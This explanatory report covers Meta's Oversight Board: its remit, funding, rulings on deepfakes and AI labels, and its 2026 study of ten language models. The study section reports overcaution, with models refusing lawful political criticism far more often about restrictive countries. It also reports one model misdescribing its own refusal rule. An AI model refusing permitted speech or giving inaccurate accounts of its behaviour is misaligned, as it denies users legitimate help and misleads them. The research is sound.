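# Meta's Oversight Board and Community Forums on Generative AI

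## What the Oversight Board can decide and who pays for it

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds generative AI. This includes language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text on request, and the chatbots and image tools that run on them. Meta gets outside views on this technology through two standing channels, the Oversight Board and the Community Forums. The Oversight Board, a panel of experts that Meta set up in 2020 and pays for through a trust, reviews the company's decisions about what people post. In the Community Forums, run with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, samples of the public discuss how chatbots and AI agents should behave. People who ask who outside Meta has a say over its AI usually look to these two channels because each gives outsiders a regular role in the company's affairs and leaves a public record.

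The Board is older and more formal than the Community Forums. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the idea in November 2018. In a letter published with the first charter (Facebook, 2019), he promised that the company would carry out the Board's rulings on content and said he hoped other companies might one day join. The Board took its first cases in October 2020 and had 20 members in July 2026, according to the Oversight Board (2026).

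### How a case reaches the Board

Most cases start with a user whose post Meta took down, or who reported a post that Meta left up. The user first appeals to Meta. If Meta stands by its decision and the content is eligible, the user gets a reference number and has fifteen days to appeal to the Board, under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025). Meta can also refer cases to the Board. It is supposed to send those that are both "significant", meaning severe, large in scale or important to public debate, and "difficult", meaning there are strong arguments both for removing the post and for leaving it up.

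The Board rules on very few of the submissions it receives. In 2024 it received 558,235, eight from Meta and the rest from users, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 submissions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Staff draw up a shortlist using criteria set by a committee of Board members. Meta then conducts a legal review of the list and may remove ineligible cases, such as those where a ruling could expose the company to criminal liability, under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024). The committee chooses from the remaining cases by majority vote, normally within 90 days of the appeal or referral.

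A panel of five members then takes each standard case, with at least one member from the region that the post mainly affects. Meta supplies the post, its history and the company's reasons. The panel can ask for more information, but Meta may refuse on technical, legal, privacy or safety grounds, or if it judges that the Board does not reasonably need it. Every panellist must vote. The whole Board sees the draft and can send the case to a new panel by majority vote. The Board aims to rule on a standard case within 90 days of the case's announcement and must rule on an urgent one within 30. When Meta concedes that it was wrong about a post and reverses its decision, the Board can issue a shorter summary decision, as it did 31 times in 2024.

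### What binds Meta

A ruling on a post is binding. Meta has seven days to restore the post, remove it or put a warning screen over it, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way, if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. Meta says it has implemented every decision so far.

The Oversight Board's rulings are "binding" because Meta has committed to obey them, not because any statute requires it to. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, observes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024) that the rulings look like those of a court but "technically bind no one".

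Recommendations carry even less weight. The Board's rulings on individual posts are final, but it can only advise Meta on its general practices and on the rules that govern billions of posts. Recommendations usually accompany a ruling and might call for a clearer policy or a better notice to users. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may decline them. The same applies to policy advisory opinions, which are longer pieces of advice that Meta requests on a policy question.

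### Posts and models

A rule about what users may post differs from a decision about how a model is trained, instructed or released. If someone asks an image generator for a fake photograph of a politician and posts the result on Facebook, the Board can order Meta to take the photograph down and recommend that Meta label others like it. Whether the generator should have refused the request is a question of model behaviour, which Meta's engineers settle earlier through the training data, standing instructions and filters. Taking down the post changes none of these. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice in a private conversation, there may be no post for the Board to review.

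Neither the Oversight Board's charter (2023) nor its bylaws contain a clause on chatbots or models, so whether the Board can review what Meta's own chatbot produces depends on its general powers. The charter gives the Board "no authority or powers beyond those expressly defined by this charter", and those powers concern content that users or Meta bring to it. Under the bylaws, the Board can review "Organic content created by users on Facebook or Instagram", such as posts, photos, videos and comments. The bylaws exclude messages and everything on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram Direct, which rules out most places where a person would talk to a chatbot privately.

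Under the current rules, the Board therefore cannot rule on a chatbot's answer unless a user copies it into a post. The answer then becomes that user's content, and the Board can rule on it like any other post. A public comment written by a Meta chatbot would be a harder case, because it would be a comment on Facebook that no user had created.

Meta may refer further types of content to the Board. When it launches a new feature with an appeals process, it "may make this content available for the board's review", but it doesn't have to. It could also request an advisory opinion, though the charter limits these to Meta's content policies. Even if a chatbot's answer came before the Board, the Board could only allow or remove content, or uphold or reverse a label such as a warning screen. It could not order Meta to retrain a model unless Meta chose to add that remedy.

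The Board also cannot widen its own remit by a vote. Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the Board. Meta amends the parts of the bylaws that set out which content is eligible, after consultation and with the consent of the trust's managers. The Board wants to work with AI companies, but this would require changes to the governing documents, and Meta has not moved forward with those changes, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026), which draws on earlier coverage by Engadget.

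The Board's remit has still grown. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta's own half-yearly account, announced the Board's first review of how the company disables accounts, which had been outside its casework. By June 2026 the Board was voicing "due process concerns" about those bans, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026). Turner also counts a ruling on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement as an expansion, but that ruling covered material on Meta's platforms, not the company's models.

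### The record on recommendations

Most of the Board's reach lies in advice, so it matters how much of that advice Meta takes. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them, so a recommendation that Meta studies and then drops could count towards the 80%. An appendix by Meta is more informative because it lists 89 recommendations by current status: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and two on which Meta plans no further updates.

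Meta does that counting itself. The Board keeps a separate tally and asks for published evidence before it accepts that Meta has done something. Its annual report gives the position on 18 August 2025, when it had made 317 recommendations:

| Status in the Oversight Board's count | Number | Change from previous annual report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Implemented, shown by published information | 60 | +15 |
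| Partly implemented, shown by published information | 47 | +17 |
| Progress reported | 89 | +8 |
| Implemented or already done, on Meta's word only | 47 | +5 |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | −3 |
| Declined | 34 | +2 |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | +10 |

The rows add up to 315, two short of the total. The Board's headline figure is 74%, which also includes work in progress and work that Meta says it was doing anyway. Based on published evidence alone, Meta had fully or partly implemented 107 recommendations, about a third. Adding those that Meta says it implemented, but without published evidence, brings the share to just under half.

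Some of the changes Meta made were large. In 2024, for example, it began labelling AI-made and AI-altered content after the Board's ruling on an altered video of President Biden. The numbers are at best a rough guide to the Board's influence, because each recommendation counts equally, whether it concerned the wording of a notice or a policy applied across all of Meta's platforms.

### The trust and its money

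Meta funds the Board through a trust, which owns a company that hires the staff and contracts with the members. Meta put in $130 million when it established the trust in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022. The Oversight Board explained at the time that Meta cannot take the contributions back and that the trust can spend them only on the Board.

Accounts of Meta's next commitment, in 2024, differ. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), citing a blog post by the Board, put it at no less than $30 million a year for three years. The Board's annual report describes it as "a contribution of $30 million" that would secure operations through 2027. The two amounts differ by at least $60 million, and the published totals do not show which is right. Engadget put all the money received from Meta at "over $280 million", a figure Tolomia repeated in May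 2026, but the payments announced in 2019 and 2022 already add up to $280 million. Either much of the $90 million had not reached the trust by then, or the smaller figure is correct, or Engadget's total was out of date.

By spring 2026, Meta had told Board members that it might stop funding the Board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relied on unnamed sources. Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. As context, Platformer cited Meta's shift from human to automated moderation and its search for savings to pay for AI infrastructure. One option under discussion was a break with Meta, after which the trust would create a new body to do similar work for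 other platforms.

On 28 May, Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough to secure operations through 2028 and would keep referring difficult cases. He gave no amount, as the early Reuters story noted. The figure of $13 million comes from later press coverage. *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, published by heise online, credits it to Reuters, among others. This is the best available figure and is compatible with the Board's announcement, though the announcement does not confirm it.

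The sum is not large by the Board's earlier standards. At $30 million a year it would last a little over five months, so funding "through 2028" implies that the trust still has money, that the Board will be smaller, or both. Tolomia, again following Engadget, added that only half of the already reduced money for 2028 had been transferred. The top-up does not settle what Platformer had reported about the years after 2028.

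### Can a body that Meta funds be independent of Meta?

Critics have doubted the Board's independence from the start. Douek calls the Board a "made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator". Meta selects the trustees, who formally appoint the Board's members. When the money runs low, the trustees have to ask Meta for more, and under the bylaws Meta decides on future funding after reviewing how effective the Board has been. Members who want the Board to survive therefore have a reason to avoid the disputes with Meta that would most threaten it.

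The doubts grew in January 2025, when Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. Zuckerberg had once justified the Board by saying that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech alone. Critics asked what the Board was for if Meta was now making them alone. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies* reported this question and the Board's plans to examine the new rules.

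The Board replies by pointing to its structure. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* presents the trust agreement as protecting members' judgment from Meta. The agreement does offer real protections, since Meta cannot reclaim money it has paid in, the trustees cannot remove a member over a content decision, and members' pay does not depend on how they rule.

The Board can also point to its record of criticising Meta. In April 2025 it publicly rebuked the company over the January changes and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). In October 2026, less than five months after the top-up, the co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections (Oversight Board, 2026). They criticised a series of moderation failures involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil, according to IANS's *Oversight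 Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026).

This is fairly strong evidence that members say what they think about the cases in front of them. It is much weaker evidence of broader independence, because a funder doesn't need to influence votes if it can shrink the staff, send fewer cases or keep a subject off the docket. In an open letter to AI companies at the start of October 2026, the Board wrote that an independent oversight body must be independent of the companies it oversees, as Sina Finance (2026) reported. Yet Meta still chooses the Board's trustees and has announced no funding for it beyond 2028.

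## The altered Biden video and later rulings on AI-generated media

Meta's present labels for AI content go back to a seven-second clip of Joe Biden, then US president. In October 2022, Biden voted in the midterm elections with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter, and they exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed one above her chest, where she told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the moment of contact so that he appeared to be touching her inappropriately. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted the altered clip with a sexual song lyric on the soundtrack and a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile".

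Other posts with the same clip had gone viral that January, but this one had fewer than 30 views and no shares. Another user reported it as hate speech, and Meta closed the report without review. On appeal, a human reviewer left the post up. The user then appealed to the Board, which ruled on 5 February 2024.

### Why the Board upheld Meta and criticised its rule

At the time, Meta removed a video as manipulated media only if someone had used AI to make or alter it and it was likely to convince an average viewer that a person had said words they never said. The clip met neither condition, because it was looped with ordinary editing and showed Biden doing something he had not done, with no invented speech. In the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the majority therefore upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up, adding that the edit was too obvious to pass for untouched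 footage. Some members would have removed the post anyway. They argued that viewers could take it as evidence of a serious crime, and that only removal would prevent the harm to Biden's reputation and to the election.

The Board called the rule incoherent because neither condition had much to do with harm. Meta would remove a fake confession made with AI but leave up a fake assault, or the same confession spliced together by hand. Meta said that when it wrote the rule, it considered videos involving speech the most misleading and the easiest to detect, but the Board doubted that this was still true. The rule also left out audio, which co-chair Michael McConnell called "one of the most potent forms of electoral disinformation" in a Board press release. Meta had published the rule in two places, and one version, apparently by mistake, applied to videos likely to make people believe they were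 made with AI.

To decide what Meta should do instead, the Board applied a test from human-rights law, which requires a limit on speech to serve a legitimate aim and be the least restrictive measure that works. Preventing people from being misled is not enough by itself, because political opponents often disagree about which claims are misleading. Protecting the right to vote is a legitimate aim, but the Board reasoned that even then a label would usually address the deception without removing the speech. Removal could also feed accusations of a cover-up, and moderators who struggle to identify misleading content would take down too much.

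The Board saw a weakness in its own remedy, since people might assume that everything without a label was genuine if Meta labelled only a small portion of altered media. Partly for that reason, it advised Meta to leave photographs out for now.

### What Meta changed in 2024

On 5 April 2024, Meta committed to implementing all three of the Board's recommendations in full, according to *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company's public list of its responses. In June 2026, the list still marked each one as in progress.

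The Board had asked Meta to cover audio as well as video, content showing people doing or saying things they had not, and every method of alteration. The current rule covers all of these and also still images, which goes beyond the Board's advice. The Board was not solely responsible for the change, since Meta had told it before the ruling that an update was coming.

The Board also wanted one policy that named the harms Meta was trying to prevent, such as interference with voting. It is less clear whether Meta did this. Meta reserves its stronger labels for content that is especially likely to deceive the public about something important. This standard limits the labels to serious subjects, but it describes the deception rather than the harm that would follow.

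Finally, the Board asked Meta to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and to label it instead, along with every identical copy. Meta began labelling a wider range of content in May 2024. It now has three labels, and the fullest public account of them comes from a later ruling, the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026):

| Label | Content it covers | How Meta applies it |
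|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Content with signs of AI, or that the user discloses as AI-made | Automatically to still images with suitable metadata; to video and audio if the user discloses AI use or Meta's policy team steps in |
| High Risk | Digitally made or altered content that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter | Only by Meta's in-house policy teams, after human review |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs of AI | Only by Meta's in-house policy teams, after human review |

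None of the labels automatically reduces a post's reach, though people who try to reshare the post may see a pop-up. The Biden clip would get no automatic label under this system, because it is a video and nobody used AI to make it. It could get a label only if the in-house teams noticed it, which is unlikely for a post with fewer than 30 views.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, people saw the AI Info label on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. Facebook users clicked the label or otherwise acted on it about once in every 15,000 views. The Board had asked for the number of labels applied in the first 90 days, a period that ended before October. The figures also leave out the two high-risk labels, so they are useful for judging the scale of labelling but provide very little evidence of whether deceptive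 posts were labelled.

### The fake video of Haifa

On 15 June 2025, two days into a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a user in the Philippines posted an AI-generated video of smoking, wrecked buildings on a Facebook page presented as a news source. The video had overlaid text labelling it as live from Haifa, a city in northern Israel. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video drew more than 700,000 views.

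Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems never sent it to a human reviewer. Software that detects possible misinformation sent it to Meta's outside fact-checkers the day it appeared. They never reviewed it, which was not unusual, because Meta flags more posts than they can handle. The news agency Agence France-Presse identified a very similar TikTok video as fake. However, Meta applies a fact-checker's rating only to identical or nearly identical posts, and the Oversight Board thought the added text might have prevented a match.

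Meta argued that the video could stay up because it was unlikely to contribute to imminent physical harm, the test for removal set out in Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). The Board agreed but ruled on 10 March 2026 that the video should have carried the High Risk AI label. Meta's policy teams had looked at the post only after the Board took the case, and by then they thought it was too late for a label to matter. In its own research, the Board found several versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post, none of which had a label.

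The post was gone by the time of the ruling, so Meta could not label it. The Oversight Board had asked Meta about the accounts behind the page, and Meta investigated and disabled three of them for offences that included misrepresenting identity and artificially boosting engagement. This also removed the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, one of Meta's programmes for creators. The Board's binding decision came almost nine months after the war, which lasted less than two weeks, and had less effect on this post than the Board's questions did.

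The larger problem was that Meta relies on people to disclose that their videos are AI-made. Someone running a fake news page to deceive people will not do that. Some members also thought a label was too weak for wartime and wanted Meta to show such posts to fewer people or stop recommending them.

Much of the Board's advice therefore concerned provenance, the record of where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a standard for embedding that record, known as Content Credentials, in a file. If an AI tool attaches the record when it makes a picture, any platform can read it and add a label. The Board acknowledged that users can easily strip the data out before they post. An invisible watermark instead puts a signal into the picture or sound itself.

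The Board also wanted a separate Community Standard, as Meta calls its published rules, for AI-generated content. In 2024 it had told Meta to disregard the method used to make a fake. In 2026 it reasoned that rules on deception and rules on origin serve different purposes, since plenty of AI content deceives nobody and users may still want to know where it came from. The 2026 position appears to reverse the earlier one, but the two are compatible. However, the newer position depends on technology that can reliably identify AI-made content at scale, which the Board had considered infeasible in 2024.

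On the day of the ruling, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, said that Meta's response would determine whether it had "any real impact". Meta responded on 8 May 2026:

| What the Board asked Meta to do | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Find dangerous misinformation in crises without waiting for outside partners to flag it | Already does this |
| Write a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content | Declined |
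| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use or other digital alteration | Assessing feasibility |
| Show users Content Credentials whenever they are available | Implementing in part |
| Invest in stronger detection of AI-made images, audio and video | Implementing in part |
| Put provenance data and invisible watermarks on the output of Meta's AI tools | Implementing in part |
| Apply the high-risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |

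Meta accepted none of the Board's recommendations in full this time, after accepting all of them in 2024. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, called the refusal to write a separate standard a "missed opportunity". He also questioned Meta's claim that it already finds dangerous misinformation on its own. Meta had pointed to a list of harmful claims that it draws up with experts before critical events, but such a list is of limited use in an unexpected war. Mansour was also wary of the feasibility assessments because a few earlier ones had lasted more than two years.

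### Other rulings on deepfakes and altered media

Two rulings in June 2025 dealt with how consistently Meta enforced its existing rules. One concerned a manipulated audio recording, supposedly of a call about rigging elections in Iraqi Kurdistan. The Board asked Meta to label every post containing the recording and to show its labels in each user's chosen language. Meta had already promised to label all identical copies after the Biden ruling, but in August 2025 it agreed to do so only in part.

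The other case was about a gambling advertisement that used a manipulated likeness of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo. Meta's fraud policy already banned people from posing as celebrities to run scams. The Board wanted ordinary reviewers to enforce the ban, and suggested giving them signs to look for, such as a watermark or a voice out of sync with the video. Meta said in August 2025 that it would assess the idea, and was still assessing it in June 2026.

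Meta and the Board have also disagreed about how much Meta tells users about its labels. After a ruling on protest footage paired with chants in support of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, the Board asked Meta to explain its different labels to users. Meta replied in February 2026 that it already did. A month later, in the Haifa ruling, the Board wrote that the only detailed public description of the labels was in its own decisions.

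Labeling a sexual deepfake as AI-generated does not settle whether the person shown consented to it. In 2024 the Board ruled on explicit AI images of public figures. Meta restricted such images under a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". It agreed to replace "photoshop" with a broader term but declined to move the ban into its rules on adult sexual exploitation. The Board also asked Meta to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and to treat AI generation as a sign that the person shown had not consented. Meta said in September 2024 that it would assess both changes, but it had not decided on either by June 2026.

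That month the Board ordered Meta to remove a sexualised deepfake from Instagram and found that such impersonations are "non-consensual by default", according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026). The Board was particularly concerned about people who are not public figures, because they often have to find and report the videos themselves.

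The Board agreed to review an apparently AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, who was leading Hungary's opposition when the video appeared and later became prime minister. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* explains that the Board dropped the case without a ruling in May 2026, after the user deleted the post.

On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two more deepfakes. One showed a Labour councillor in Scotland apparently saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She and another user reported it, but no human at Meta reviewed the post until the Board raised it. Meta then decided that the video broke no rule and needed no AI label. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the majority ruled that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence.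 A minority thought the target was the councillor's supposed opinions, and that political speech deserved more protection.

The councillor ruling left the Biden principle in place, since the video was removed for hate speech and not for being fake. Without the hate speech, most members would have kept it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority preferred the milder AI Info label, and another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice. That is a serious objection to the Board's whole approach, because labelling is a less restrictive alternative to removal only if Meta does it, and it did not in the Haifa or councillor cases.

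The second video was a mock fitness lesson made from a news interview with a young woman who volunteered for a women's health campaign. It showed her announcing an official health appointment and giving advice on eating while she ate junk food. Meta had left the video up because its harassment rule on unwanted manipulated imagery did not cover fabricated conduct, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). The Board had objected to a similar gap in the manipulated media rule two and a half years earlier.

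By this point the Board was frustrated with the rules as a whole. *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026) reported that the Board also wanted Meta to prioritize AI content that users report.

### Watermarks on the output of Meta's own tools

The rulings changed Meta's labelling rules and decided what happened to individual posts. In the Haifa case, the Board also asked Meta to change its AI tools so that everything they make carries watermarks and provenance data. It cited a study in which only some of the images and videos from those tools carried Content Credentials and received proper labels, and it called the reports "concerning". The lapse was harder to excuse because Meta sits on the steering committee of the coalition that wrote the standard.

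Meta accepted this recommendation in part. By summer 2026 it was using a watermark called Content Seal to identify material from its tools, including its new image model, Muse Image. It had also released a public scanner, according to a guide to detection tools by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). Reuters tested the scanner in July and found that it missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped, one of the most common edits people make before posting a picture.

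It is hard to say how much the Board contributed to this. Meta introduced Meta Seal, a set of open-source tools for embedding invisible watermarks in images, video, audio and text, before the Haifa ruling. The Board therefore did not start Meta's work on watermarks, but it may have sped up their use in Meta's products.

A watermark also doesn't affect what a model will produce, since it only helps people identify a fake afterwards. In Meta's list as of June 2026, none of the recommendations on manipulated media calls for a model to refuse a request or for Meta to train one differently, and none concerns what Meta's chatbot tells people.

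Public criticism changed one of Meta's image tools much faster. On 7 July 2026, four months after the Board had asked for watermarks, Meta launched Muse Image inside its chatbot, with a feature that let users tag public accounts and use publicly available content to make new pictures. Users and the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA objected, and Meta announced three days later that it was dropping the feature, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026).

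## The Board's studies of AI models and its approach to AI companies

The Board came to AI through content moderation. In 2024 it published a paper on how platforms use AI and automation to moderate posts, a subject close to its usual casework. In 2026 it tested whether ten language models, including one from Meta, would help people criticise governments. It published the results in July in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, this was the Board's first research on an issue not directly related to social media moderation.

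The question came out of cases about governments pressing Meta to remove posts. If a country bans criticism of its king, a platform can block a critical post there and leave it up everywhere else. A language model that has learned to follow the ban may refuse to write the criticism for anyone, including people in countries where it is legal. Other companies' products that run on the same model can then refuse too.

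### How the Board tested the models

The ten models came from six companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board gave each model seven requests. Two were for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support that leader or institution, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the leader or institution and a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

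The Board made these requests about ten jurisdictions. It classed Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive because they actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as permissive because they have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. Each jurisdiction had four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. The Board repeated every request five times, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

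The Board sent all the requests in English in March 2026 from an internet address in Australia. To test the models themselves, it accessed them through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off their optional safety filters. The results therefore do not show what a person would see in Meta's chatbot or any other consumer app, where the company may add its own instructions and filters.

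The Board counted a response as a refusal if it declined the task outright or avoided it, for example by producing a flyer that praised its target or an opinion that never reached a yes or no. Human reviewers labelled 1,090 responses, and the Board used their labels to build automatic classifiers for the rest. On a fresh sample of 390 responses, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. The errors followed no pattern by model or jurisdiction, so they are unlikely to explain the main result.

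### What the models refused to write

That result concerns the flyers and limericks. On average, models refused 14% of these requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% about restrictive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. Models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups, and they refused 94% of violent requests for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones.

The Board also ran a regression that allowed for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. The estimated odds of refusing to write criticism were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain because the study compared only ten jurisdictions, even though it collected thousands of responses.

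The average also hides large differences between models. The Board's text gives both rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Company | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
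| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Three of these models showed little or no gap, so a model doesn't have to treat the two groups differently. Google's two models differed widely in the size of their gaps, even though they were from the same generation.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the second-largest gap in the table. Each rate is based on at most 200 responses (two prompts, five jurisdictions, four targets and five repetitions), so the model refused about 60 requests concerning restrictive jurisdictions and none concerning permissive ones. The sample is effectively smaller because the 200 responses come from only 40 different requests, but a difference between zero and 60 is still unlikely to be due to chance.

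The refusals clustered around certain leaders. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticising the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and did the same for the king of Thailand and the king of Cambodia. It refused only one of five about the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, and none about the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Many refusals came without a reason, but one about Xi described such material as potentially "sensitive or illegal in certain jurisdictions, including China".

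The Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, so this statement is weak evidence that Chinese law shaped the model. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make flyers about Xi and the Saudi crown prince, it cited a rule against targeting any political leader, but it then produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III.

### Support and protest

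Models that were willing to give opinions also treated authorities in permissive and restrictive jurisdictions differently. They were more likely to recommend supporting the authorities in permissive jurisdictions, and more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the authorities in restrictive ones. Both differences were statistically significant, though with wide margins of error, and came mostly from a few models that seldom refused such questions.

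Llama 4 Maverick contributed heavily to both. It never recommended supporting the authorities in a restrictive jurisdiction, and it nearly always cited human rights in its written reasoning. Yet for all five restrictive jurisdictions, it also sometimes answered that there were no good reasons to protest.

Concern for the user's safety may explain part of this. Across all the models, 57% of the answers against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12% in permissive ones. But the question was whether there were good reasons to protest, and danger to protesters does not remove those reasons. DeepSeek's models showed a different pattern, with DeepSeek-V3 answering favourably about China's authorities in all 60 of its responses and DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of its 56.

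Models that refuse very little may also be more willing to write violent material. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused to write a critical flyer or limerick, and they were also the most willing to fulfill the violent requests. Gemini 3 Flash produced an argument for violence against the authorities 46% of the time. A low refusal rate is therefore not a good measure of how well a model handles political speech.

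### How far the results go

The Board does not claim to know why the gap exists. Models might pick up restrictive norms from their training data, or companies might introduce them later while training a model to be cautious. A company might also restrict some subjects deliberately. The Board suspects that the more consistent refusals come from the later stages of training, but it tested only outputs and could not examine any company's internal processes.

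Taiwan's results are hard to explain by law alone. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, higher than one of the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. (The Board's breakdown for Taiwan appears to have some rows switched, since its figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models do not match those in the text, but the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 do match.) Some models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems, whatever the law.

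Models may have refused the flyer request because of the danger to protesters rather than because of foreign speech laws. The Board illustrates its concern with demonstrators in Brisbane, Australia, who want to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia, but its prompt put the protest in the country concerned. Most models refused the limerick, which mentioned no protest, less often than the flyer. Asking for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane would have been a better test of whether foreign speech laws affect people in free countries.

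The study also covered only one language and one point in time. Requests in Thai or Arabic, or from inside the restrictive countries, might produce different results. Several of the companies have since released newer models, and the Board cautions against applying its figures to other versions. The study is good evidence that this kind of disparity existed in widely used models in March 2026, but it can't show whether Meta's current models have it.

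### Advice that nobody has to answer

The Oversight Board ended by advising AI companies to disclose government requests that affect what their models produce, at every stage from training to release, and to publish a policy on demands that conflict with human-rights law. It said users should be told which legal restriction caused a model's refusal and which jurisdiction it came from. It also advised companies to check for inherited speech restrictions throughout development and to share what they know with businesses that build on their models.

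Much of this carries over from the Board's work on posts. The Board had earlier asked Meta to tell users when it removed their content because of a government request, and Meta began doing so in 2024. A model developer would find this harder because it may not know why its model refused a particular flyer, whereas a platform knows when it has removed a post at a government's request.

The advice is not binding on any of the six companies. Engadget pointed out that the Board has no formal way to influence their policies. The Board also did not issue the advice as formal recommendations to Meta, which would have required a public response. Engadget's coverage included no reply from Meta or any of the others. Carozza told the outlet that the findings pointed to "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders".

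The Board says Meta had no role in the research. It analysed Llama in the same way as the other nine models. The Board published an unflattering result about its funder's model, which is evidence of its independence. But it used no inside information from Meta. It tested a model available to any paying customer, so a university could have done the same study.

### Teenagers' chatbots and AI moderators

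Two other projects were still under way in late 2026. The first is a white paper on how companies should govern chatbots for users aged 13 to 17, which does not appear to have come out yet. The Oversight Board's call for comments, *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds*, was online by early May 2026. The Board asked for evidence on age limits, parental controls, restrictions on certain prompts, and how well safeguards work in languages with little training data. It criticised companies that simply limit chatbots to adults, because teenagers also have rights to information, education and expression.

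The second project is about language models as moderators. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules, and said the models could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of human reviewers to disturbing material. They also worried about bias, invented facts, and poor handling of sarcasm and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results and offered to assess the system independently.

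By October the Board had some of the access it wanted. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study that would draw on "early, confidential access" to the deployment of Meta's new enforcement system. The Board was still inviting public comments, including on how to audit such systems and when they should pass a decision to a person. Its report, which will give guidance to the whole industry, does not appear to have been finished by early December.

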